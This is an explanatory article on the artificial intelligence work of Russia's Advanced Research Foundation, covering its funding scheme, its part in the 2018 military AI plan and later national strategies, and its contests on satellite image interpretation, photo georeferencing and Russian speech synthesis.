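# The Artificial Intelligence Work of Russia's Advanced Research Foundation

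## What the Foundation is and how it funds research

The Advanced Research Foundation (in Russian *Fond perspektivnykh issledovaniy*, FPI) is a Russian state fund for early-stage defence research. It pays for work on ideas that may well fail and passes the results to the armed forces, other government bodies and industry. Its first fields included robotics, new materials, microelectronics and hypersonics, according to the state news agency TASS. Artificial intelligence became prominent in March 2018, when the Foundation announced proposals on the subject for the Defence Ministry.

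President Vladimir Putin signed the founding law, Federal Law 174-FZ, on 16 October 2012. The lower house of parliament had passed it on 28 September and the upper house on 10 October, as Russian Aviation reported in *Vladimir Putin signed the law on establishing the Foundation for Perspective Studies* (2012). Dmitry Rogozin, then deputy prime minister in charge of the defence industry, had presented the bill as a way to close a gap with the West after 20 years of stagnation in Russian military science.

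The Foundation's broad legal purpose, in the English wording of spbtech.ru's directory entry *Foundation for Advanced Research (FPI)*, is to promote high-risk research for national defence and state security, seeking military, technological or "socio-economic" results. Its four main functions are to develop a scientific understanding of threats critical to defence, their causes and how to remove them; to set the main directions of high-risk research; to find and test promising ideas; and to develop the best ideas into projects and finance them. The first function is unusual for a research funder, and it helps to explain why the Foundation later offered advice on national AI priorities.

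The Foundation has many names in English because the Russian word *perspektivny*, meaning "promising" or "forward-looking", has no neat equivalent. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned people and organisations, lists Advanced Research Foundation (ARF), Foundation for Advanced Research and Russian Foundation for Advanced Research Projects, among others. Russian Aviation used Foundation for Perspective Studies, and the state agency RIA Novosti used Future Research Fund in its report on the new law, *Putin Signs 'DARPA' Future Research Fund Bill* (2012). The Foundation is also called Foundation for Advanced Studies.

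A board of trustees heads the Foundation. Putin appointed its first 14 members and made Rogozin chairman, as Rogozin announced on Facebook and TASS reported. Rogozin also chaired the Military-Industrial Commission, the government body that coordinates arms programmes and the defence industry, so the Foundation started under the same leadership as the rest of the sector. Andrei Grigoryev, a retired lieutenant general, became the first director in early 2013. According to the Moscow Times article *Military Research Agency Chief Appointed* (2013), Rogozin had wanted someone with wide technical knowledge who was also a "fireball".

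Many reference works still list Grigoryev, but OpenSanctions, which draws on the Russian tax service's company register, names Maxim Vakshtein as general director, without a starting date. Some sources put the Foundation's staff at about 240, but that figure is undated and may be old. Neither the Foundation's own description of its funding nor the profiles by Western analysts include an annual budget. The Foundation is under sanctions from the United States, the European Union, Switzerland, Ukraine, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, and Taiwan restricts exports to it.

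### From proposal to demonstrator

*О Фонде перспективных исследований* ("On the Advanced Research Foundation"), an undated slide deck from the Foundation with figures up to 2023, describes four forms of support. A preliminary project (*avanproekt*) is a small first piece of work on a proposal. A "targeted exploratory laboratory" gives a research team a workplace and wages to pursue a question. A full project develops the technology into a working prototype. Support for adoption comes last and helps get the finished result to a user.

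Technology readiness levels measure progress along this path, from 1 (researchers have observed a basic principle) to 9 (the technology has been proven in use). Early work at the Foundation takes an idea from level 2 to level 3, usually understood as the step from a concept on paper to a first experimental proof. Later work takes it from level 3 to level 6, where a prototype performs in conditions similar to real use.

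The sums differ enormously. The Foundation lists four ceilings:

- 3 million roubles, for up to a year
- 15 million roubles, for up to a year
- 30 million roubles a year, for up to three years
- 2 billion roubles, over two to three years

The 2 billion rouble ceiling is almost certainly meant for a full project. It is worth between 20 and 30 million dollars at the exchange rates of the 2020s, and is more than 600 times the smallest ceiling. The Foundation can therefore explore many ideas with small awards and reserve large ones for a few. Applicants for the smallest awards defend their proposals before the Foundation's management board. Proposals for the 15 million and 2 billion rouble awards go to its scientific and technical council, and the board of trustees also hears some proposals. A contract follows a few months after the application.

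The rules for laboratories are the most distinctive part of the scheme. The Foundation directs these laboratories itself, recruits mostly young specialists by competition, and pays by the month. It sets wages at the highest of four averages (for the enterprise, for the employee's category there, for the industry and for the region), then adds a 30% bonus for good work and a 10% bonus for creating intellectual property. Overheads may not exceed 10%, and the price of a project may not include profit. An organisation that hosts such a laboratory therefore earns almost nothing from the contract, but it can gain people, equipment and perhaps a result it can use.

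A successful Foundation project ends with a demonstrator, which is a working prototype that shows a technology is feasible, rather than a weapon or product ready for service. Others in the Russian arms industry use the word in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021), a long study from the US research organisation CNA, reports that the developers of the T-14 Armata tank announced that its unmanned version would serve as a demonstrator of robotics and would not go into mass production. The Foundation's ground robot Marker is also a test bed. Vityaz, an unmanned submersible that the Foundation developed with the Rubin design bureau and the Defence Ministry, is in effect another. It reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench in May 2020, which proved that it could make the dive but did not settle whether the navy needs a fleet of them,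 or at what price.

A system at Level 6 still needs a good deal of work, most of it expensive. Someone has to test it in the field with ordinary soldiers or sailors, fix what breaks, and take it through official acceptance trials. A factory has to learn to make it in quantity from parts it can buy. The forces need manuals, training, spares and repair shops. Above all, a customer has to place an order. AI software tuned to the conditions of a trial may also do much worse in different weather or terrain, or against an opponent who tries to fool it.

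The Foundation's legal duty ends earlier, so none of this is a failing on its part. According to Siberian Federal University's summary of the law, *Принят закон о Фонде перспективных исследований* (2012), the Foundation must develop ideas into projects that yield a "theoretical and (or) experimental" justification for practical use. On that wording, a convincing theoretical case could be enough, without any hardware.

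### What the output figures count

By the Foundation's own count, its work produced 878 pieces of intellectual property between 2013 and 2023. Of these, 253 (29%) went to federal bodies and state corporations, and the Foundation licensed another 514 (59%) to organisations. It held 81 in projects still under way, and 30 were being transferred. These four figures add up to the total, so the breakdown has no category for results that found no user.

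The Foundation gives its results to the state free of charge for defence and security purposes. For dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, it can sell the rights, license them for a fee, or transfer them to a company in return for a stake. Whole teams can also move when a laboratory becomes a new enterprise.

The 87% figure measures the share of items to which others have acquired legal rights. A licence shows that an organisation has permission to use an item, and perhaps that it was interested enough to sign, but not that anyone built a product or that a military unit received one. One project can also generate several items, because Russian law treats a computer program, a database, an invention and a trade secret each as separate intellectual property. The 10% bonus gives laboratory staff a reason to register as many as they can.

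The Foundation's definition of success is generous too. It regards a project's results as "realised" once a federal body or state corporation uses them in its own research and development, which seems fair. But it also counts results that feed into a strategic planning document, help to form a new line of research, or go into another of the Foundation's own projects. A technology could meet this standard in several ways without leaving the laboratory. The deck omits the figures needed to judge how much reaches the armed forces: the number of projects started, the number abandoned, and the number of results in equipment that the Defence Ministry has bought.

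### How far the DARPA comparison holds

Almost every account of the Foundation compares it to DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which has funded speculative military research since 1958. RIA Novosti used "DARPA" in its headline the day after Putin signed the law. CNA's newsletter *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) called the two "roughly analogous", and Edmonds and colleagues repeated the phrase a year later, citing the Foundation's own website.

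The Foundation's mission resembles DARPA's. Both bodies exist to take risks that an ordinary military customer would avoid, and both stop well short of mass production. They differ more in how they work. DARPA has no laboratories of its own, and its programme managers, who stay for a few years, place contracts with companies and universities. The Foundation forms laboratories, chooses their staff and sets their pay. Edmonds and colleagues describe it as home to numerous laboratories for aerial, ground and underwater robotics, along with a robotics centre.

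The Foundation resembles DARPA but operates on a much smaller scale. DARPA spends around 4 billion dollars a year, enough to pay for well over a hundred projects at the Foundation's highest ceiling. The Foundation caps its largest projects at 20 or 30 million dollars and starts others with about 40,000. An exact ratio would require the Foundation's annual budget, which is not available here. Lower Russian wages and prices narrow the gap somewhat.

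The Foundation's projects also have fewer possible buyers than American ones. An American project can be taken up by one of the armed services, a big contractor or a start-up with private investors. The Foundation names as its customers the Defence Ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Trade, state corporations and "others". It has a route for start-ups, but the Russian economy offers them less than the American one does. Edmonds and colleagues found that state-owned companies led Russian AI and that much of the money was federal, and they reported worries in Russia that this dependence discouraged risk-taking. They could not tell whether private firms were joining the military effort at all. A good prototype may therefore go unused if a single ministry isn't interested.

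The Defence Ministry also has its own research campus, the ERA Technopolis, which it opened in 2018 and made its main centre for AI development in 2019. The Foundation cooperates with ERA on autonomous systems and AI. This partly resembles American practice, since the US military services keep their own laboratories alongside DARPA.

### What is public and what is not

Most of what outsiders know about the Foundation comes from its own statements, Russian state news agencies, and Western studies of open sources. These sources overlap heavily. CNA's work relies on Russian-language open material, and Edmonds and colleagues note that their military chapter drew more on Russian news reports than their chapter on government did. When a Western study makes a claim about a Foundation project, the claim often originated with the Foundation, so a second such study repeating it is not independent confirmation.

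Edmonds and colleagues warn that many people who write about AI in Russia may not understand it, and that reports often credit a system with "AI components" but give little further detail. Readers also learn almost nothing about how well a system works from the statement that it "uses neural networks". A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a person wrote. To teach one to find aircraft in satellite pictures, engineers run it on thousands of pictures in which the aircraft are already marked, and a training procedure adjusts the weights slightly after each error. How well the network performs depends on those examples, and engineers can find out only by testing it on new pictures.

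Autonomy is the degree to which a vehicle senses, decides and acts without an operator's command. A robot that a soldier steers by radio has practically none, one that drives itself around obstacles to a point on a map has some, and one that picks its own route and task has much more. Russian announcements tend to use the word for all of these.

Most arguments about the Foundation are hard to settle because the relevant facts are secret. It starts all its projects in the interests of defence and security, and chooses which ones to publicise. Full test results, the terms of individual contracts and the military's verdict on a finished prototype seldom become public. Neither do failures, although a fund set up to take risks should have many.

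## The Foundation's part in setting AI priorities

In March 2018 the Foundation announced proposals for organising the Defence Ministry's work on AI. The four proposed lines of work were image recognition, speech recognition, control of autonomous military systems, and information support for weapons over their life cycle. The list comes from one sentence in Samuel Bendett's *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up* (2018). Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology and a co-author of the CNA study by Edmonds and colleagues, described the proposals again in an interview with Mind Matters (2020), so both accounts come from him.

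Image recognition software finds and names objects in pictures. According to Bendett, military experts expected AI to speed up the analysis of satellite images and radar data by picking out targets and unusual enemy behaviour. They also hoped for a "library of goals" to help weapons with recognition and guidance. "Goals" is probably a mistranslation of "targets", since the Russian word *tsel* means both.

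Speech recognition turns spoken words into text or into commands for a machine. An army could use it to search recorded radio traffic, or to let an operator whose hands are busy control equipment by voice. Control of autonomous systems covers the software that lets a vehicle navigate, avoid obstacles and share tasks with other vehicles. The Foundation was already testing such software on Nerekhta, an unmanned ground vehicle.

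The fourth line concerns a weapon's life cycle, which runs from design through manufacture, service and repair to disposal and produces records at every stage. Software can search those records for signs that a part is about to fail, so that a depot can order a replacement in time. The Foundation later gave TASS a similar list of the AI technologies that would be most in demand for defence: image recognition, autonomous navigation, speech processing and forecasting how complicated systems behave. The first three match the proposals. The last may restate the life-cycle line, because an aircraft engine is a complicated system, but the phrase could cover much else.

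The proposals were more likely a common set of priorities for a ministry with scattered projects than detailed engineering standards, such as data formats or test methods. Bendett wrote that they would "standardize" AI development along the four lines, but nothing in his description suggests that the Foundation had gone into such detail, and in 2020 he called them "four principles" for how AI should develop. One state corporation was leading a three-year-old programme with the Russian Academy of Sciences, several universities and more than 30 private companies, while a directorate of the ministry was running its own competition for robotics designers. Money was also short. Bendett put Russia's annual domestic investment in AI at about 700 million roubles (12.5 million dollars), roughly a third of the Foundation's ceiling for a single large project.

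### The March 2018 conference and its ten points

The same month, the Defence Ministry held a much broader discussion, a conference for Russian and foreign developers and users of AI, with the Ministry of Education and Science and the Academy. The organisers wanted to take stock of AI worldwide and plan how Russia's universities, laboratories and companies could compete. Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu called on civilian and military designers to work together. Realnoe Vremya's *Russia to develop national AI roadmap in 2019* reports that his deputy, Yury Borisov, said AI would help Russia prevail in cyberspace and win information wars.

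Ministry officials then released a ten-point plan. Bendett (2018), in *Here is How the Russian Military Is Organizing to Develop AI*, summarised it in English and added his own comments:

1. Consider a consortium on big data and AI, which Moscow State University and one of the Academy's research centres had proposed.
2. Step up efforts to create a Fund for Analytical Algorithms and Programs, as a source of expertise on automated systems.
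3. Prepare a state system for training and retraining AI specialists.
4. Build an AI laboratory at the ERA Technopolis.
5. Prepare proposals for a National Centre for Artificial Intelligence.
6. Study long-term and medium-term trends in AI, including foreign research and social effects.
7. Hold military games on how AI changes operations at the tactical, operational and strategic levels.
8. Prepare proposals for a system to check whether AI technologies meet set requirements.
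9. Discuss all of this at two security forums in August 2018.
10. Hold an AI conference every year.

The Defence Ministry has a role in seven of these points. The Foundation has a role only in points 5 and 8, neither of which mentions the ministry. The Foundation's tasks were thus national, even though its proposals that month had addressed only the ministry.

Under Point 5, the Foundation and the Academy were to propose a centre that would build up a stock of research results for later use, develop infrastructure for innovation, and support both theoretical research and promising projects in AI and information technology. Bendett compared it to the Joint AI Center, through which the US military was trying to combine its separate AI efforts. The comparison is loose, because the American centre belonged to the Defense Department, whereas a research fund and a scientific academy were to design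 the Russian one, and its remit included theory. Bendett also listed prototypes that the Foundation planned for image recognition, for training and imitating human thought, for complex data analysis and for absorbing new knowledge. Most of these go well beyond the four lines.

Point 8 gave the Foundation the leading role, supported by the Academy, the Ministry of Education and Science and the federal agency that then managed research institutes. They were to propose a system for assessing whether "intellectual technologies", a literal translation of a Russian term for AI, met given requirements. In practice, someone must first set a requirement, such as the share of vehicles a program must find in a set of aerial photographs and the number of false alarms it may raise. An independent tester then runs the program on photographs its developers have never seen and passes or fails it. Such tests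 matter most for neural networks. Bendett's summary does not specify who would have set the requirements, or whether the system was for military products, civilian ones or both.

Both assignments were to "prepare proposals". Neither gave the Foundation a centre to run, a budget or the power to approve or reject software.

### Who wrote the plan

Bendett credited the plan to different bodies in different articles. In July 2018 he named the two ministries and the Academy as organisers of the conference and wrote that Defence Ministry officials had released the plan. In March 2019 he wrote in *Russia Racing to Complete National AI Strategy by June 15* that the Foundation, the Academy and the Defence Ministry had "assembled" it. Six months later, in *Sneak Preview*, he again credited the two ministries and the Academy, but not the Foundation.

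The March 2019 article is therefore the main evidence that the Foundation co-wrote the plan. This is plausible, since the Foundation had its own proposals ready that month and the plan gave it work. But a body can be given a task in a plan it did not help write. The safest reading is that the three organisers issued the plan and the Foundation contributed to it to an unknown extent.

The plan's status is also unclear. In July 2018 Bendett wrote that it was not yet an official roadmap. By January 2019, in *Russia: Expect a National AI Roadmap by Midyear* (Bendett, 2019), he was calling it a draft roadmap. Realnoe Vremya reported the draft roadmap and the list of suggestions as two separate products of the conference. The Realnoe Vremya article is worded so much like Bendett's that it probably relied on his and misread a sentence, so it is weak evidence for a second document. In Russian government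 usage a "road map" is a formal plan of measures. The ten points are better described as a list of recommendations because, although they name responsible bodies, they set almost no deadlines and no budgets in Bendett's summary.

### The move to civilian authors

By October 2018 the government was working on another roadmap for AI, as part of a national programme called Digital Technologies. State media described its purpose in commercial terms, saying it would list projects to remove barriers to widely used technologies and would predict market demand for AI. The organisations drafting it included the Academy's Institute for System Programming, two technical universities, the Speech Technology Center, the state investor Russian Venture Company, the nuclear corporation Rosatom and the country's largest mobile operator.

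According to Bendett, the Foundation and the Academy took part in both this work and the March plan. The roadmap's public description did not name the Defence Ministry. The Foundation was thus one of the few links between the military and civilian efforts, though Bendett did not specify what it contributed.

The programme appears to have increased state spending, but this is uncertain because Bendett described the earlier figure in two ways. Bendett counted about 719 million dollars for 2019 to 2021, compared with 28 billion roubles (419 million dollars) that the government had planned in late 2017 to spend by 2020. In April 2018, however, Bendett had described the same 28 billion roubles as a forecast of private investment, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

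A national strategy soon superseded the roadmap. The government's Agency for Strategic Initiatives suggested one, and on 27 February 2019 Putin ordered state bodies to produce it by 15 June. Bendett thought the strategy might build on the ten-point plan. In May Putin asked Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and a leading promoter of AI in finance, to combine the competing ideas. He received Sberbank's draft for review that summer.

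Bendett judged that the draft, like the 2018 plan, asked for research centres, laboratories and training. Much of the rest concerned schools, hospitals, data and tax incentives. Researchers at the Academy, which had helped organise the 2018 conference, complained that the draft defined artificial intelligence incorrectly. Bendett also noted that nobody knew whether the civilian work would cross over to the military.

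### What the 2019 strategy kept

Putin approved the strategy on 10 October 2019 through Decree 490, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The original text mentions neither the Defence Ministry nor the Foundation, and it sets out no military uses of AI. The strategy's goals cover national security, living standards, public order and a competitive economy. One clause would let AI systems make certain decisions for state bodies, except in functions that protect the security of the population and the state.

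The strategy expects "funds" that support science, technology and innovation to help carry it out. The Foundation could fit that description, but so could several civilian funds. The job of coordinating the participants went to a government commission on digital development.

Four of the ten points have a clear counterpart in the decree:

| Ten-point plan, 2018 | Nearest provision in the 2019 strategy |
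|---|---|
| 1. Consortium on big data and AI | An association to coordinate companies and research organisations |
| 3. State training system | AI courses at every level of education, plus retraining |
| 6. Monitoring of AI trends | Research to forecast AI technology and its social and ethical effects |
| 8. System for checking AI against requirements | Unified systems of standards and conformity assessment, with certification |

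The other six, including the National Centre, have no obvious equivalent. The strategy calls for data centres and shared facilities for chip development, but not for one institution to lead AI research.

All four of the Foundation's lines of work also appear in civilian form in the strategy, which counts computer vision and speech recognition among AI technologies, treats robotics and unmanned transport as related fields, and lists predicting equipment failures as a business use. These similarities are weak evidence of the Foundation's influence, because most specialists would have divided up the subject in much the same way, and almost any national AI plan includes training and standards. Bendett pointed out that the White House's AI strategy of February 2019 resembled the Russian ten-point plan in just these respects.

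Point 8 is the more specific overlap. Sberbank's draft had already called for national standards for testing, certifying and confirming compliance. The final text adds common safety and compatibility standards for software, and reference test conditions for comparing programs. National policy now covered the need that the Foundation was to address in 2018, though the strategy does not credit the Foundation or give it a role.

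Part of that work went to Technical Committee 164, a national committee on AI standards. Slides from Moscow State University (МГУ, 2024) describe it as the Russian "mirror" of an international committee, SC 42, and list the civilian standards agency Rosstandart among the Russian committee's supervisors. The decision to create SC 42 was made at a meeting in Vladivostok in October 2017, five months before the Defence Ministry's conference, so Russia had a reason to set up such a body regardless of what the Foundation proposed. Writing standards is also only half of point 8, because products still have to be tested against them.

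It is unclear whether the Foundation and the Academy ever submitted their proposals on points 5 and 8. Bendett does not follow up on them in his 2019 articles, and they could have gone to the government without being published.

### Who sets priorities now

Civilian bodies have remained responsible for the main public documents on AI. Decree 490 ordered the government to add a federal AI project to its Digital Economy programme. The project's founding document, called its passport (2020), came from the digital development commission, which also coordinates the strategy. Putin updated the strategy in February 2024. Bondar's study for the US think tank CSIS, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), found that the strategy favours practical uses of AI over competition with the United States and China in frontier research. The strategy's targets for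 2030 include 15,500 new AI specialists a year, up from 3,048 in 2022, and about 14 times as much computing capacity.

Military priorities are harder to see. The main document is the State Armament Programme, a secret ten-year plan for re-equipping the forces. In June 2025, Putin ordered that the plan focus on AI and other advanced technologies. Two months earlier, he had pressed for Russian-made AI in automated command systems at a meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission, the body under which the Foundation operates. The Foundation may therefore have more influence on military plans than the civilian documents suggest, but there is not enough public evidence to tell.

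The Defence Ministry also has its own department for AI development. In June 2023 the department met representatives of more than 30 defence companies, research and teaching organisations and military commands to discuss AI standards, staff training and a Russian system to help commanders make decisions. Standards and training were points 8 and 3 of the 2018 plan. Now that the ministry had its own department to pursue them, it had less need of advice from an outside fund.

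In November 2025 Putin called for a National Headquarters to direct the use of AI across regions and industries, saying that existing working groups lacked administrative weight. On 26 February 2026 he created a presidential Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies. Its remit covers Russian language models, computing infrastructure, electronic components, energy supply and regulation, and links economic modernisation to defence and security. Its members include the defence minister and the director of the FSB, the domestic security service. Bondar describes the Headquarters and the commission as two bodies in her summary, but elsewhere she presents the commission as the result of Putin's call, so the Headquarters may not exist separately.

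Economic officials and large companies are prominent in the commission's work. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential administration, and Dmitry Grigorenko, then a deputy prime minister, chaired its second meeting on 15 July 2026. The Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) shows that the ministers of finance, industry and digital development attended, as did the head of Sberbank, the chief executive of the online retailer Wildberries and an adviser from the technology company Yandex. In November Putin replaced Grigorenko as co-chair with another deputy prime minister, Dmitry Chernyshenko, as Vesti (2026) reported in *Путин включил Чернышенко в состав комиссии по вопросам ИИ вместо Григоренко*. None of these accounts mentions the Foundation, but none lists all the members.

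The question behind point 8 is unresolved. A draft AI law that the government published in March 2026 would create a class of "trusted" AI systems and involve the security services in certifying them. If parliament adopts it, the law would take effect in September 2027. It exempts defence and security uses, so by Bondar's account it would tighten control of civilian AI and leave the military to set its own tests.

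On 26 November 2026 Putin proposed updating the strategy again, along with the national action plan, because AI had reached a new level of independence, according to Kommersant's *Путин предложил обновить национальную стратегию по ИИ* (2026). The current strategy runs to 2030, and the new one would run to 2036, according to both Kommersant and Izvestia's report on the same speech (2026).

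## Recognising images and speech with neural networks

Image recognition headed the AI priorities that the Foundation announced in March 2018, but its work on the subject began earlier. In 2016 it launched an open contest for software that interprets aerial and satellite pictures, together with the Skolkovo Foundation, which supports technology companies at a state-backed innovation centre near Moscow. The Russian word for this kind of interpretation is *deshifrirovanie*, which English-language reports sometimes translate as "decoding" or "decrypting", although it has nothing to do with ciphers. An analyst working by eye marks what is in a picture, such as a runway, a bridge or a row of parked trucks.

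### The contest of 2016–17

The Foundation's announcement set out three stages. Teams had from October to December 2016 to train their software. A qualifying round followed in December and January, and the final took place in January and February 2017. The company Forexis was the technical partner.

The software had to recognise and classify infrared photographs taken from aircraft and visible-light images taken by satellites. The two can look very different. A thermal infrared camera picks up a warm engine at night but not the colour of the paint, while a visible-light satellite camera needs daylight and a clear sky. The announcement mentions only the "infrared range", which also includes wavelengths close to visible light, so the aircraft cameras may not have been thermal. A neural network trained on one kind of picture usually does badly on the other, so a team would have needed training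 examples of both.

The organisers wanted to compare Russian methods and to find research teams whose technology could replace the human operator. They promised the winner or winners a contract for a Foundation project. Entrants could also become Skolkovo residents and receive up to 5 million roubles from Skolkovo, about 80,000 dollars at the time. The contract could have been worth far more, since the Foundation's limit for a single large project was later 2 billion roubles.

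A contest like this is a cheap way to choose a contractor, because the funder sees how each program performs before committing much money. It is also a small version of the system the Foundation was asked to design in 2018 for checking AI against set requirements. But the winners' names and scores are hard to find, and the Foundation may never have published them. Without the scores, outsiders cannot tell whether any team's program came close to replacing an analyst.

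### The 2019 image interpretation project

In January 2019 the Foundation's press service described a project on the same subject. According to TASS's *Russian research agency to design AI-based technology for decoding satellite images* (2019), the software would automatically identify objects on the ground, such as aircraft and vehicles, and determine their type, for example whether a vehicle was a car or a truck. In some cases it would also determine the model, such as a Kamaz or a ZIL, two Russian makes of truck.

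This could be the project promised to the contest winners. The timing fits, but TASS did not mention the contest. It also gave no contractor, budget, deadline or accuracy figure. The Foundation was describing work in progress, and no published result seems to have followed.

Each step from "vehicle" to "truck" to "Kamaz" requires more detail in the picture. As an illustration, take a truck 7 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, seen from directly above:

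| Ground covered by one pixel | Truck's size in pixels | Total pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 7 × 2.5 | about 18 |
| 0.5 metres | 14 × 5 | 70 |
| 0.3 metres | 23 × 8 | about 190 |
| 0.1 metres (low-flying aircraft) | 70 × 25 | 1,750 |

At half a metre per pixel, the truck's 70 pixels are enough to distinguish it from a car, which fills about 30. Identifying the make is much harder. Many older ZIL trucks have a bonnet in front of the cab, whereas a typical Kamaz has a flat front because the driver sits above the engine. From above, a bonnet 1.5 metres long covers at most 3 pixels by 5, and a shadow or a tarpaulin can hide it. The Foundation was therefore sensible to qualify its claim with "in some instances".

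Civilian teams in Russia were also training networks on satellite images, but to find larger objects. A month before the Foundation's announcement, Skoltech (2018), a private university in Moscow, reported that its AeronetLab had extracted and classified more than 20,000 buildings to estimate where people live. Kasatikov, Umarov and colleagues (2023), in *Training of Neural Networks to Decipher the Road Network*, used images from Resurs-P, a Russian civilian satellite whose sharpest images have pixels of roughly a metre. A road is visible at that scale because it continues for kilometres, but a parked truck is only a blur.

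### How a network finds a truck

People label the training pictures by drawing a box around every truck and recording its type. This is slow, and the whole collection may include only a few dozen examples of an uncommon truck model.

The usual design for such work in those years was the convolutional neural network. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the picture. At each position, the program multiplies the brightness of each pixel by the weight over it and adds up the results. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 in every row responds to vertical edges. Over an evenly lit field, the total is zero. Over the edge of a bright roof, where each row of pixels has brightness values of 20, 20 and 200, each row gives 180 and the total is 540.

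Training sets these weights. A network has many filters arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Early layers tend to respond to edges and corners, and later ones to combinations of them, such as a long rectangle with a shadow along one side.

The trained network then detects and classifies objects. In detection, it marks the position of each suspected object, usually with a box, and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. In classification, it assigns the object to a category, such as car or truck. The user sets a threshold, say 0.6, and the program reports only objects that score higher. Lowering the threshold finds more of the real objects but also produces more false alarms.

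False alarms matter a lot when most of the ground is empty. In a made-up example, a program searches 10,000 image tiles, each 250 metres square, which together cover 625 square kilometres. Trucks appear in 50 tiles, and the program correctly flags 45 of those tiles. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,950, which is about 100. The program classifies 99% of the tiles correctly, yet more than two-thirds of its alarms are false.

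The program would still help an analyst, because checking 145 tiles is much quicker than checking 10,000. But the 2016 contest aimed to replace the analyst, and the program is not nearly good enough for that, because someone still has to discard the 100 false alarms and nobody will look at the 5 tiles where it missed a truck. If the error rate on empty tiles fell to 0.1%, the program would produce only about 10 false alarms, and four out of five alarms would be correct.

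Error rates also change with place and season. A network trained on summer pictures may fail on snow, where the contrast between a vehicle and the ground is reversed. A different camera angle, a camouflage net or an inflatable decoy can also make it fail. If the test pictures come from the same scenes as the training pictures, engineers will not notice the problem and their scores will be too high. A fair test uses pictures from places and seasons absent from the training set. Neither the contest announcement nor the TASS report includes enough detail to show whether the Foundation tested software this way.

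### A contest with a named winner

The outcome of another Foundation contest, again with Skolkovo and Forexis as partners, is public. The contest was about georeferencing, which here means working out where a photograph was taken. The account comes from *Intelligent Image Georeferencing Technology Gets Support from the Foundation for Advanced Research*, an undated India Education Diary article that reads like a university press release.

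Entrants' software had to recognise road signs, number plates, advertisements, landmarks and natural landscapes, all of which are clues to a location. The finalists were teams from one company and four universities and academies, including the Mozhaysky Military-Space Academy. A team of an associate professor, a postgraduate and an undergraduate from the St Petersburg Electrotechnical University (LETI) won the award for best technical solution.

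The LETI team's method deals with two common weaknesses of neural networks. Programs of this kind usually divide the map into cells and classify each photograph by cell. People take far more photographs in Paris than in Yakutia, so if the cells are equal in area, a network can score well by guessing the popular ones, a problem known as imbalance. It may also overfit, fitting its training photographs so closely that it does badly on new ones.

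The team drew its cells so that each contained the same number of photographs. Where photographs are scarce, the cells must therefore be very large, and even a correct answer gives only a rough location. The article does not discuss this drawback. The team also added a step that classifies the type of scene, because no network could store every place on Earth.

India Education Diary suggested using the technology in self-driving vehicles, augmented reality and geographic information systems, and to work out where archive photographs were taken. It would also be useful to intelligence analysts, since people often post pictures of troops and equipment online without naming the place. The Foundation offered the team a contract to continue the work for one of its customers, which the article does not name. This is the best public example of the route from contest to contract that the Foundation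 advertised in 2016. However, the article gives no accuracy figures, and its account ends before any contract was signed.

### Speech synthesis and speech recognition

Speech recognition was the second of the Foundation's priorities in 2018, but the contest it announced that November was for speech synthesis, which turns text into sound. The Foundation told TASS that synthesis could replace a human operator in distance learning and in informing the public during emergencies. Both uses are largely civilian, although the Foundation's legal purpose does include "socio-economic" results.

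Speech recognition and speech synthesis need different data and different tests. A recognition program has to work for any speaker, including people who mumble, have strong accents or talk over engine noise. Engineers can score it by counting the words it gets wrong. A synthesis program needs only one good voice, so its developers can record a single speaker in a quiet studio. Because there is no single correct way to read a sentence aloud, developers ask listeners to rate the result, usually from 1 to 5, and report the average as a "mean opinion score".

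Public data for Russian speech synthesis was scarce when the contest opened. Seven months later, Gabdrakhmanov, Garaev and Razinkov (2019) of Kazan Federal University, in *RUSLAN*, released 22,200 recordings of one person with matching text. At a little over 31 hours, it was the largest annotated collection of Russian speech from a single speaker. The team trained a network on the recordings and had listeners rate the speech it produced. The team had no stated connection with the Foundation.

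Russian is awkward to synthesise because ordinary spelling does not show which syllable to stress. *Zamok* means "castle" with the stress on the first syllable and "lock" with the stress on the second. Stress also changes how vowels sound, so an unstressed "o" is more like "a". A program that reads out emergency instructions has to work out the stress from context. *A Data-Centric Framework for Addressing Phonetic and Prosodic Challenges in Russian Speech* (2025) introduced an annotated dataset, Balalaika, and found that models trained on it did significantly better than models trained on existing datasets.

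The results of the Foundation's contest do not appear to be public, and neither does any Foundation project on speech recognition. The lack of a public recognition project is notable because recognition has the clearer military value. The Foundation may have left the subject to others or kept its work secret.

Civilian work gives some idea of the difficulty. *Pisets* (2025) describes a Russian system that transcribes lectures and interviews for scientists and journalists. It is built partly around Whisper, a recognition model from the American company OpenAI that sometimes produces sentences nobody spoke. To prevent this, the developers use one model to locate speech and a second to filter out other sounds before passing the recording to Whisper. All three model designs originated in American laboratories. Lectures are also much easier to transcribe than battlefield radio, with its static,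 slang and code words.

### Broader aims, tools and laboratories

The Foundation's plans for AI were more ambitious than these contests suggest, but Bendett's 2018 list describes them too vaguely to test. "Imitating human thought" sets no task that a program could pass or fail, and "analysing complex data" could describe almost any program. "Absorbing new knowledge" may refer to the technical problem that a network trained on new examples tends to get worse at what it could do before. For example, a network that has learned to find trucks and is then trained only on ships may begin to miss trucks. The Foundation does not seem to have published a prototype or a test result for any of these aims.

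There is also no clear public record of the Foundation funding AI chips, training software or a dedicated neural network laboratory. Edmonds and colleagues mention only robotics laboratories. Some of these presumably train networks for their vehicles, but that is a guess.

Platform-GNS, the best-documented Russian tool for this kind of work, is a software package for building and training image recognition networks. GNS is the Russian abbreviation for "deep neural networks". GosNIIAS, the state research institute for aviation systems, developed the package for the Ministry of Industry and Trade. Its undated description, *Унифицированная программная платформа* ("Unified Software Platform"), does not mention the Foundation. The ministry is one of the Foundation's customers, but that does not show that the Foundation had a part in the software.

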